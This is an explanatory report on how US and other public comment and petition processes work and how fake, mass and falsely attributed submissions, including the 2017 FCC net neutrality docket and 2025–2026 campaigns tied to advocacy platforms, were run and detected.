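# Protecting Public Comment and Petition Processes from Machine-Generated Submissions

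## What comment and petition processes are for, and what counts as abuse

Public comment and petition processes are formal ways for people outside government to present information, arguments or demands to officials. In a comment process, a public body publishes what it plans to do and invites written responses before it decides. In a petition process, members of the public choose the subject and collect signatures. Governments designed both for paper but now run them largely through web forms, which a program can fill in many thousands of times. In the past decade, some US agencies have received millions of responses to a single proposal, including many under the names of people who never sent them. Language models have since made it easy to give every response its own wording.

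What counts as abuse depends on how officials use the submissions. The consequences of a petition depend on how many signatures it gets, so each forged signature moves it closer to a result. A comment process exists mainly to collect facts and arguments, so the harm from a forged submission is less obvious.

### Notice and comment, step by step

The main US procedure dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023), an agency starts by publishing a notice of the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.

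The agency also opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, its supporting documents and the comments. "Interested persons" may then send written data, views or arguments. The Act sets no length for the comment period, but Executive Order 12866, which governs White House review of major proposals, recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fullest official description of how agencies handle comments. Staff may first pick out duplicates, post comments to the public site and pass them to specialists, who analyse them, sometimes with software that groups comments by issue. The agency then responds, normally in the introduction to the final rule, which must include a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. A substantive rule usually cannot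 take effect until 30 days after publication.

The Act requires agencies to consider the relevant matter in comments, and courts have interpreted this as a duty to answer every significant comment, meaning one that raises a relevant point and that, if true, would require a change in the proposal. Suppose an agency proposes to require a certain valve on fuel tanks, and one engineer writes that the valve sticks in hard frost. If the engineer is right, the rule has to change, so the agency must address the point even though only one person raised it. Fifty thousand postcards reading "I oppose this rule" contain no such point. Agencies need not reply to each letter separately, and they routinely give one answer to many letters that make the same argument. But if an agency fails to answer a significant comment, a court may strike the rule down.

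The Act does not require commenters to say who they are, so it does not require agencies to check. Name requirements varied widely when GAO compared agencies' comment forms in December 2018. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) form had no name fields, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required commenters to enter something in the first name, last name and organisation fields.

The Act also does not require agencies to count opinions. The advice to commenters on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, states that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. People disagree about whether the number of comments on each side should still carry some weight, but no agency has to adopt the majority view in its docket.

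### When agencies may skip comment

The Act exempts several categories from this procedure, including rules on military and foreign affairs, rules on grants and benefits, and general statements of policy. It also lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds for "good cause" that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must publish its reasons with the rule.

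GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (August 2026) has the most recent figures, covering January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 1,177 major rules in that period, and GAO identified 128 (about one in nine) that were issued as interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which generally take effect before the public comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116, or 71 percent. They most often said that waiting would be contrary to the public interest (75 rules) or impracticable (53), and much less often that comment was unnecessary (13). The pandemic raised the total, since 55 of the 128 rules responded to COVID-19.

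Commenting after a rule has been issued is a weaker form of participation. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received them on 109, from one comment to more than 120,000 per rule. However, agencies generally have no obligation to respond to these comments, and 64 of the 116 rules had no later final rule in which to respond. When agencies did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented that they had considered the comments.

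Direct final rules are the only part of federal rulemaking where, on paper, a hostile submission can stop a rule automatically. An agency uses one when it expects no controversy, and must withdraw it if adverse comments arrive. In practice, the agency judges whether a comment warrants withdrawal, and in all 12 cases that GAO examined, the agencies let the rule stand.

Agencies may soon use the good-cause exception more often. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed them to repeal regulations they consider unlawful, and to skip notice and comment where the exception allows it. GAO says the longer-term effect is not yet known. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea 2026) argues that some current efforts go beyond sensible reform and threaten practices that support good governance. None of the three statutory grounds for good cause mentions the quality of the comments an agency expects,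 so a fear of fake submissions fits the exception poorly at best.

### Petitions work by number

US law gives an interested person the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A petition in this legal sense is a reasoned request, and one person can file it because the statute sets no minimum number of signatures.

The petition systems of the UK Parliament and the European Union work differently, because a published signature total triggers official action. On the UK Parliament's petitions site, the government responds to a petition at 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 the petition can be considered for a debate. The European Citizens' Initiative lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. An initiative needs one million signatures within twelve months, and it must reach a minimum number in at least seven of the 27 member states. The minimum depends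 on each country's seats in the European Parliament and is 69,120 in Germany and 4,320 in Malta. The Commission must then say what it will do and why, though it may decline to propose anything.

Forged submissions affect petitions and comment processes differently. Two hundred invented signatures on a British petition that stands at 9,850 will produce a government reply that the real signatures alone would not have triggered. Two hundred invented comments on a proposed rule trigger nothing by themselves, but they matter if one contains a factual claim that the agency takes seriously, if they slow the staff searching for significant points, or if journalists and legislators treat the total as a measure of public opinion.

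### Where comments arrive, and how many

Most federal agencies take comments through Regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration runs. It is the public website for the Federal Docket Management System, which agency staff use to handle the files. Bulk filers can submit comments from their own software through a programming interface. Agencies on the system also accept comments by post or hand delivery, and some by email, so a check on the web form covers only some submissions.

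Some agencies have built their own systems. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet services, has the Electronic Comment Filing System. It accepts short "express" comments and longer "standard" ones, through either a form or a programming interface that lets one party file in large numbers. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, staff receive comments sent through its form as emails. They review each comment before loading it into a database called the Comment Letter Log and posting it publicly. These were the arrangements when GAO examined both agencies in 2019.

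*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), by two former federal officials who used to read and answer comments, provides the broadest recent count. In early November 2026, Regulations.gov had 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The average is about 317 per docket, but almost no docket is close to that average because a small number of very large ones hold much of the total. Few dockets have 100,000 or more comments.

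Large dockets are becoming more common, and they account for the growth in published comments, from about 46,000 a year in 2000 to 2007 to 279,000 a year in 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine report that the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. The earliest figures are shaky because agencies moved to Regulations.gov gradually and some loaded old files with odd dates. Published comments are also fewer than submitted ones, because agencies withhold some. The site's submission counter was a poor guide to the number submitted, because until September 2026 any commenter could inflate it at will (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*).

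For a typical docket the median is the better guide, and the available one is older. The policy-data company FiscalNote analysed comments from 2014 to 2019, including the FCC's. Dermody, in *How Regulatory Comments Have Changed from Obama to Trump*, reports the results for the last three Obama years and the first three Trump years:

| Comments per docket | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
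| Median | 3 | 3 |
| 90th percentile | 65 | 60 |
| Mean | 253 | 2,605 |
| Largest docket | 2.1 million | 22.1 million |

The mean rose tenfold mainly because of a few enormous rulemakings, especially a single FCC proceeding in 2017, while the ordinary docket did not change.

Most organised comment campaigns are smaller than their reputation suggests. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, a study by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, found that campaigns aimed at the EPA had a mean of 10,487 submissions and a median of 408.

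These figures give officials a rough scale. A docket with a few dozen comments is already busy, one with a few thousand is unusual, and one with 100,000 is among the rare cases that make the news. The SEC's 2026 proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly is one of them. It had drawn more than 170,000 letters by 8 August, 99.5 percent of them opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. That total is not evidence of fraud, since many investors had reason to object.

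### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The standard vocabulary for suspicious submissions comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work and advises them on procedure. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) includes advice on three kinds of comment that agencies had begun to find hard to manage.

Mass comments are large volumes of comments from members of the public, often identical or nearly identical letters that an organisation has drafted for its supporters. The EPA's 2014 proposal to limit carbon emissions from power plants drew more than four million comments. The Conference said that wide participation of this sort is not in itself a problem. It does create practical difficulties for staff, who have to sort, store and read the comments.

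Software, rather than a person, produces the substance of a computer-generated comment. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, had a language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, submitted them to the federal comment site and later withdrew them.

Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not send them. According to the New York Attorney General, 9.3 million comments were filed under false identities in the FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

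These labels describe different properties of submissions: how many there are, who or what wrote them, and whether they are falsely attributed. Any combination can occur, and all three occurred together in the 2017 proceeding.

| Submission | Mass | Computer-generated | Falsely attributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 members of a charity each send its form letter | Yes | No | No |
| The charity's software rewrites the letter for each member, who approves it | Yes | Arguably | No |
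| A nurse has a chatbot turn her notes into a letter and signs it | No | Arguably not | No |
| Someone writes one letter by hand and signs it with a neighbour's name | No | No | Yes |
| A contractor has a model write 50,000 letters and signs them with names from a marketing list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2021 definition is hard to apply to the cases in the second and third rows. It depends on whether software generated the "substantive content" of a comment. The nurse supplied the facts and the opinion, and the chatbot supplied the sentences, so on a natural reading the letter is hers. It would not be if she had typed only "write a letter against this rule", but an official who sees only the finished letter cannot tell which happened. The Conference adopted its wording before chatbots were in everyday use and is now looking at the subject again. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a project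 on processing public comments, as Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reported, and in October it asked the public for views.

Only the comments in the last column are deceptive by definition. A form letter is openly what it is, the same words signed by thousands of people. Machine-written text can mislead, as the Conference warns, for instance when it describes experiences that nobody had, but it can also be candid, as the nurse's letter is. A comment filed under the name of someone who neither sent nor authorised it always misstates its source, however sound its arguments. The test is whether the named person authorised the comment, not whether they sent it themselves, because advocacy groups regularly file letters on behalf of supporters who have agreed to it.

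An anonymous comment makes no claim about its author, and agencies accept such comments. A comment from an invented person does make a false claim, though there is no impersonated person to complain. GAO counts it as false identity information, along with signatures such as "Mickey Mouse", though these presumably deceive no one. In astroturfing, a concealed sponsor makes its own campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. This can deceive even when every signature is real, because it hides who organised the campaign.

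False attribution also harms the people whose names are used, may expose the sender to prosecution, and can make the comment unreliable as evidence. If a comment opens with "I have run a dialysis clinic for twenty years", part of its value to the agency comes from that experience, and that value is lost if the clinic manager never wrote it. Computer-generated comments raise the separate legal question of whether a submission that no person stands behind comes from an "interested person". The Conference noted that question but did not settle it.

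People already disagreed about how serious this problem was for rulemaking before language models became common. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022), by the same seven scholars who wrote the study behind the Conference's advice, concluded that the three types did not amount to a crisis. They knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to particular rules or to the system as a whole. Their reasoning fits the law described above, since an agency that looks for arguments and ignores totals is hard to sway with copies. But they relied on 2020 interviews with staff at a handful of agencies, which they did not present as a representative sample, and the 2017 flood they had in view was largely repeated text, with about six percent of comments unique. If every letter differed and some contained plausible technical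 claims, agencies would find it much harder to meet their duty to answer significant comments.

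## How impersonation campaigns were run before language models

The best-documented case of a comment record filled with false submissions is the FCC's 2017 docket on net neutrality, which closed five years before ChatGPT appeared. The people who filled it used marketing lists, stolen personal data and simple scripts. New York's Attorney General investigated for almost four years, so this is one of the few dockets where outsiders know who filed much of the record and how.

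In 2015 the FCC adopted net neutrality rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing content and from selling paid fast lanes. In spring 2017 its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them, and the agency took comments from 27 April to 30 August. Anyone could file through the website, through the programming interface or, for large batches, by uploading a file to the storage service Box.com. The Attorney General's office later said there were "few, if any, measures in place" against automated filing, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality* (2021). The web form was supposed to confirm each commenter's email address, but Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, could verify that this had happened for only 3 percent of comments. In December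 2017 the commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules.

### How many comments, and how many were fake

Published totals for the docket range from 21.7 million to almost 24 million, apparently mainly because people stopped counting on different dates. Hitlin and colleagues, in a study for the Pew Research Center, counted 21.7 million electronic comments from the official period. The FCC's system kept accepting comments after 30 August, and the data scientist Jeff Kao, who collected them until 27 October, had more than 22 million (HackerNoon, 2017). In 2018 the ABA Journal article *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments* gave a total of nearly 23 million. A 2019 report by Senate investigators gave almost 24 million, most likely also because of late filings.

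The Attorney General's office worked with a total of about 22 million and found in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. They came from three sources:

| Who filed them | Comments | Position | Names on the comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies hired for the broadband industry | 8.5 million | Repeal the rules | Real people who had not agreed |
| One college student | 7.7 million | Keep the rules | Generated by software |
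| Unknown | 1.6 million | Keep the rules | Fictitious, many with mailing addresses abroad |

The office judged whether a comment was fake by the name on it. It did not treat a form letter from a real supporter as fake, however many other people sent the same text. The often-quoted figure of 9.3 million comments under false identities, which SecureWorld also gives, covers only comments that supported the rules. The industry's 8.5 million are counted separately, and those are the ones that used real people's names. Subtracting both figures leaves roughly four million comments, not all of which are necessarily genuine.

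### A campaign bought from marketing companies

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T, Comcast and major trade associations, spent $4.2 million on the industry campaign (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021). Its organisers wanted to show wide public support for repeal, and wrote in internal documents of giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover". In an email quoted by Law & Crime, a broadband executive who had once chaired the FCC wrote that he wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The sponsors thought a large number of comments was worth paying for, even though the law did not require the FCC to count opinions.

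To get it, the group relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to advertisers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* puts the number of hired firms at six. On paper, the method worked like this:

1. A company offers something on a website in exchange for personal details: a gift card, a sweepstakes entry, a discounted children's film, a free trial of a male enhancement product.
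2. Next to the offer, the visitor sees an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality.
3. If the visitor accepts, the company keeps the response as a record of consent and passes the name and contact details to the campaign.
4. The campaign attaches a comment to the name and files it with the FCC.

Marketers call this co-registration. Nearly 80 percent of the industry's comments were supposed to come from it, and the rest from online advertisements. If the firms had done what they promised, people would have authorised the comments submitted in their names, though an official might still have questioned how much those who came for a gift card cared about broadband regulation.

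Nearly all the firms took names and addresses they already held or could find, and reported that these people had agreed to take part without asking them. The clearest example is LCX Digital, a small California advertising company. Broadband for America had hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. LCX said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. The investigators determined that none of them had agreed, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* (2021). LCX had copied about 1.4 million names from records that hackers stole and dumped online in 2016. It took most of the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

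Price may help explain this. The campaign's $4.2 million works out at about 50 cents per comment, before any intermediary took a share. For that money, somebody had to find a stranger, explain a dispute about telecommunications law and obtain consent, whereas copying a row from a database costs almost nothing.

The intermediaries also had checks that could not catch the fraud. Two years before the Attorney General's findings, BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* traced the comments to LCX and to Media Bridge, the consultancy that uploaded them. Media Bridge denied any comment fraud. A lawyer for the political strategist who had hired Media Bridge said that vendors had assured his firm they used public databases to verify all names and addresses. Such a check confirms that a person exists and lives at the listed address. Stolen records of real people pass it because public databases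 don't show whether a person agreed to submit a comment.

### Seven million comments from one student

The largest block on the other side came from a 19-year-old college student in California who wanted to keep the rules. The student used software to file more than 7.7 million comments, and Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* adds that the software made up the names and addresses. The student almost certainly filed the nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments that BuzzFeed News had described earlier, which had plausible names but combinations of street and city that do not exist.

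The student submitted nearly as many comments as the industry campaign, which had a budget of $4.2 million. The harm was different, because only the industry's comments impersonated real people. One appeared under the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier, and others appeared under the names of members of Congress who held the opposite view. Both kinds of comment, however, inflated the docket, and the FCC's staff could not learn from either what any member of the public thought.

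The findings still do not identify the source of the other 1.6 million fictitious comments. In an FCC statement of December 2018, Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, who voted against the repeal, pointed to roughly half a million comments from Russian email addresses. Pai replied that those comments, and the nearly eight million from disposable addresses, had supported her side (Fortune, 2018). Both cited accurate facts, but an address on a Russian domain does not establish where the sender was, so it is weak evidence of foreign interference.

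### Who knew, and who paid

The investigators could not show that the sponsors or their lobbyists had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so they did not find that either had violated New York law. The office still sharply criticised the organisers, saying they had ignored significant red flags and hidden the industry's role. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the office blamed a lack of oversight for making fraud easy. In the Administrative Conference's terms, the sponsors paid for astroturfing and also received false attribution. The evidence does not show whether they would have cared had they known.

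The long chain of contractors protected the people at the top because each company could point to an assurance from the one below it. In a separate campaign in Texas, the chair of the sponsoring non-profit told BuzzFeed News that her group had not known LCX existed until reporters began asking about its letters.

Three of the lead generators settled in May 2021 for a combined $4.4 million. A second round of settlements two years later totaled $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

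| Company | Fake comments in the FCC docket | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000, passed on from other firms | $85,000 |

The comments in the table add up to more than 8.5 million, presumably because Ifficient was an intermediary and some of its responses are also counted under the firm that fabricated them. Payments varied widely for similar conduct. LCX and Lead ID each fabricated 1.5 million responses, but LCX and its principals paid almost seventeen times as much as Lead ID, which paid two cents per comment. The six payments total about $5 million, slightly more than the industry spent on the campaign. The 2021 agreements also required the three companies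 to reform how they run any future advocacy campaign.

### The same firms in other campaigns

The first three companies to settle had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. The Attorney General's office found fraud in nearly all the campaigns it examined that involved the lead generators. Outside the net neutrality docket, the firms produced more than one million fake comments for other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. LCX produced about 900,000 of those comments in four campaigns in 2017 and 2018. They went to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling leases.

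The false signatures may matter more than the comments, because to a legislator a petition or a stack of letters is mainly a measure of how many constituents care.

State legislators spotted some of these letters because they knew the supposed senders. In February 2018, South Carolina lawmakers received many emails about the sale of a local energy company. The House majority leader saw one in a close friend's name, phoned him and learned that he had not sent it. In Texas in early 2017, more than 17,000 letters urged lawmakers to subsidise private schooling. One representative received a letter in the name of his predecessor, who said it was fake. The representative then called dozens of the other people named, and none remembered writing. LCX had worked on both campaigns. A Texas prosecutor investigated for a year and a half and closed the case without making any findings public.

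A federal agency does not know its commenters personally, so it has to ask them, for example by surveying named commenters, or look for patterns in the record. Several kinds of patterns exposed the 2017 campaigns, and some were better evidence than others.

### Disposable addresses and simultaneous filings

FakeMailGenerator is a website that gives anyone a throwaway email address on one of ten domains. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (Technology Policy Institute, 2017) reports that each domain appeared on about 900,000 comments in the FCC docket, some nine million in all. A single disposable address proves little, since the FCC published what commenters entered and a real person might have wanted privacy. But millions of people choosing for themselves would not have split evenly among ten domains the way a program drawing addresses from a list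 would.

The sending times supported the same conclusion, since these comments tended to arrive in large batches. Hitlin and colleagues found such batches across the docket. On more than 100 occasions, at least 25,000 comments arrived within a single second, and the record was 475,482, at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July. But nearly all the 19 July comments were variations on a letter from battleforthenet.com, a site that supported the rules. The FCC had invited people to file in bulk, and an organisation that collected real letters for weeks and then uploaded them in one file would produce the same pattern. The timing shows that software delivered the comments but, as Hitlin and colleagues pointed out, not whether the people named had agreed to them.

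Fabricated signing times can also be spread too evenly across the day. LCX's records for the Texas letters listed when each person had supposedly signed. BuzzFeed News found that Texans were as likely to have signed at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., whereas real internet use falls sharply at night. All 11 signers from the small town of Keene had supposedly approved their letters from internet addresses belonging to a Major League Baseball company in New York.

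### Mail merge

Identical letters are easy to find, so the industry campaign disguised some of its comments with a template. The Technology Policy Institute wrote out one sentence from such a template. It has six slots, starting with "urge", "advocate" or "encourage" and then "overturn" or "rescind". The slots have 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 alternatives, which allow 1,440 versions of the sentence. A comment with two such sentences would have more than two million versions, enough to give every member of a large campaign a uniquely worded letter.

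Kao found the template by comparing the meanings of comments. He first removed exact copies, which cut 22 million comments to just under three million different texts. He then used software to represent each text by the average meaning of its words and group similar texts. In the largest group favouring repeal, every comment was different, but all had the same tone and made the same points. When he lined them up, he could see where the template substituted words, and a single search pattern then matched 1.3 million comments. Some substitutions produced grammatical errors. Many comments called President Obama's order "a exploitation of the open Internet" because the program had changed the noun without changing "a" to "an".

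The Technology Policy Institute also found 325,498 letters based on a template that opposed the repeal. It noted that such a letter is not necessarily fraudulent, because a real person may have picked the words and signed it. It later found that form letters made up 76 percent of comments in the FCC's 2014 net neutrality docket and 90 percent in 2017. Varying the wording was new in 2017, as the 2014 form letters had repeated the same text under different names.

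Analysts who relied on only one of these traces could get a badly distorted picture of opinion. In the Technology Policy Institute's sample, 61 percent of comments opposed the repeal. After the analysts removed the FakeMailGenerator comments, 68 percent favoured it. This removed the student's comments but left in most of the industry's, which carried real people's email addresses and looked like ordinary form letters. Kao removed duplicates and whole groups of similar letters from both sides, leaving fewer than 800,000 comments. He read a random 1,000 of those and found three that clearly favoured repeal. Kao disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who supported the rules, but the two results differ mainly because of what each analysis discarded. Neither measures what the public thought, and Kao's describes only people who cared enough to write their own letter.

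### Matching names to stolen data

The evidence that best distinguished impersonation from ordinary campaigning came from outside the text of the comments. Files uploaded through Box.com carried the uploader's email address, and Jason Prechtel, a freelance journalist, obtained those addresses from the FCC. This let BuzzFeed News examine the comments one uploader at a time. It checked large samples of the email addresses on the comments against Have I Been Pwned, a site that lists which addresses have appeared in known data breaches.

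In Media Bridge's batch of 1.9 million comments, 94 percent of the addresses belonged to people whose data was stolen in a breach of a company called Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans appear in some breached database. That doesn't explain why no other major uploader's comments overlapped with this breach by more than 50 percent. A spot check of 100 comments also found names and street addresses written as they were in the stolen file, including an address with underscores instead of spaces. Both the comments and the file included a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia.

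Most of the remaining 6 percent came from the FCC's earlier docket on cable set-top boxes. About 100,000 people had supposedly commented there in 2016, and 99.9 percent of their names and addresses reappeared a year later in the net neutrality docket. No honest campaign could have persuaded nearly all of those people to comment again on a different subject. The same uploads contained the 1.3 million template comments that Kao had found, so one operation was responsible for both the disguised wording and the stolen names.

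## What the AI-assisted campaigns of 2025 and 2026 show

Since language models came into everyday use, journalists and advocacy groups have linked AI to four campaigns aimed at state and local officials in the United States. In all four, people said they had not sent messages that carried their names. The published evidence does not show that a language model wrote the messages in any of the four campaigns.

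| Campaign | Messages | People who denied taking part | Evidence that AI wrote the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas appliance rules, Southern California, 2025 | More than 20,000 emails | Three told the regulator, four told an advocacy group | None public; the platform sells AI writing tools |
| Gas pipeline, Forsyth County, North Carolina, 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 emails | A handful | None; the emails were nearly identical |
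| Air quality rules, San Francisco Bay Area | 85 emails released | At least 10 | None public; the platform advertises AI |
| Income tax, Washington State, 2026 | About 176,000 sign-ins against | More than 200 | None; a sign-in needs no text |

### The Southern California gas appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent of sales in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, according to Takemura's Canary Media article *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Households could still have bought gas heaters, probably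 at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten public comments. On 6 June 2025 it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Two months later a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, took credit in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He had hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., whose advocacy software recruits supporters for a cause and sends messages to officials in their names. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". Halfway through, the district amended the rules, which made the first emails out of date, so CiviClick ran a second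 round. Klink said it brought in three times as many emails as the first. If both men's figures are right, the first round produced roughly 5,000 emails and the second 15,000.

Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and reached its targets early. The lead generators of 2017 had also promised a client a number of supporters, and most of them made up the supporters. There is no proof that CiviClick did the same, but a guaranteed number is a reason to check how a vendor reached it.

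Both men were advertising their services, so their account alone would be weak evidence. But the Los Angeles Times reviewed public records that tied more than 20,000 of the emails to CiviClick, and district staff confirmed the link. The newspaper published its investigation in early 2026, and Government Technology reprinted it as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The reporters left open whether AI generated the comments and whether the comments changed the result, although the headline states both as fact.

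### Who sent the emails, and what wrote them

District staff grew suspicious because of both the volume and the content of the emails. In one, the sender thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura adds that several emails under different names came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence, since a platform that sends mail for thousands of people might well use one address. The thank-you note is odder, but a careless template, a language model's mistake or a supporter who signed without reading could each explain it.

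Denials from the named senders are better evidence. The district wrote to a sample of them, but only five answered, and three of those said they knew nothing about the emails. A Sierra Club campaigner then reached four people on the list, who also denied sending anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. The Sierra Club had supported the rules, and nobody knows how typical these people were. Still, unless they had forgotten agreeing to it, someone sent at least a few of the emails without permission. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion about the rest.

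CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that the company did not use AI in this campaign. According to the company, its AI helps real people personalise what they send. Supporters answer questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their household budget, and the platform drafts an email from the answers. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

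Futurism found CiviClick advertising an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" messages and unlimited subject lines. In a sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted his firm with platforms that push form letters and said it had sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" to the district. This is consistent with his denial of using AI, since a company could personalise 20,000 emails with templates or the supporters' own words. But he has not explained how the firm personalised them, and a Sierra Club adviser said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district examined language patterns and metadata in the emails and did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

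For an official, whether the named person approved an email matters more than whether AI wrote it, because an approved email is not falsely attributed.

### Who paid, and whether the emails changed the vote

Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. Besides running his own firm, he is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying company whose clients include Sempra, the parent of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules. This connection is a reason to ask whether Sempra paid, but it does not show that Sempra did, and California Strategies has more than 100 clients. Environmental groups have asked state and county prosecutors to find out who paid.

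Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), by a writer who had watched the meeting, reports that many members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

But the board was under pressure from several other directions:

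- A coalition that included the gas company had already weakened and delayed the rules before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*.
- The U.S. attorney in the region, a Trump appointee, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.
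- Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count.
- About 250 people joined the June meeting in person or online, and many of them objected to the cost.

Some of the local governments' opposition was also scripted. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* found that several cities and regional councils had sent nearly word-for-word copies of a letter from a consultant for BizFed, a business federation. Others passed a resolution he had drafted, which wrongly called the updated rules a "ban". The officials named had approved these letters and resolutions, so checking the senders' identities would not have caught the false information about what the board was voting on.

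In the sponsored interview, Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but after the newspaper began asking questions, he called the emails an important part of "a larger outreach effort" that had informed people about costs the district had failed to explain. Clevinger's boast that they "won by one vote" is slightly inaccurate, since one changed vote would have made a 6–6 tie. The emails may have mattered in a contest that close, but there is not enough evidence to separate their effect from that of the lawsuit threat or the cities' opposition.

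### Pipeline emails in North Carolina

A month after the California vote, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began to receive dozens of emails a day supporting a plan by the energy company Williams to add 24 miles of pipe to its Transco gas line in the area. The decision was up to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, not the county, but companies and their opponents both collect local resolutions to show that a community is on their side.

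In *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, Soraghan (2025) reported for E&E News that Commissioner Dan Besse counted between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical messages, one from an address beginning "sexdemon". When Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, replied to some of the senders, people told them that they had not written. Martin said these people did not know what Transco was and wanted to know why he was emailing them. He later told Carolina Political Review, for *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025), that he had seen form-letter campaigns before and nobody had ever denied sending one of those letters. Besse was struck that not one person thanked him for replying.

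A corporate representative for Williams said that residents had gone to a web page, had a chance to check a draft and sent the emails themselves, and that some might have forgotten. Mike Atchie, who handles the company's community relations, told the commissioners that Williams had asked unnamed "groups" to contact them. Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message. Atchie answered that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure".

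On Atchie's account, many of the emails were falsely attributed even if every sender had once ticked a consent box. Someone who agrees to support energy infrastructure in general has not authorised a letter about a pipeline they have never heard of. Officials checking consent with a platform should therefore ask what text each person saw and when, since a mailing-list sign-up can count as an "opt-in".

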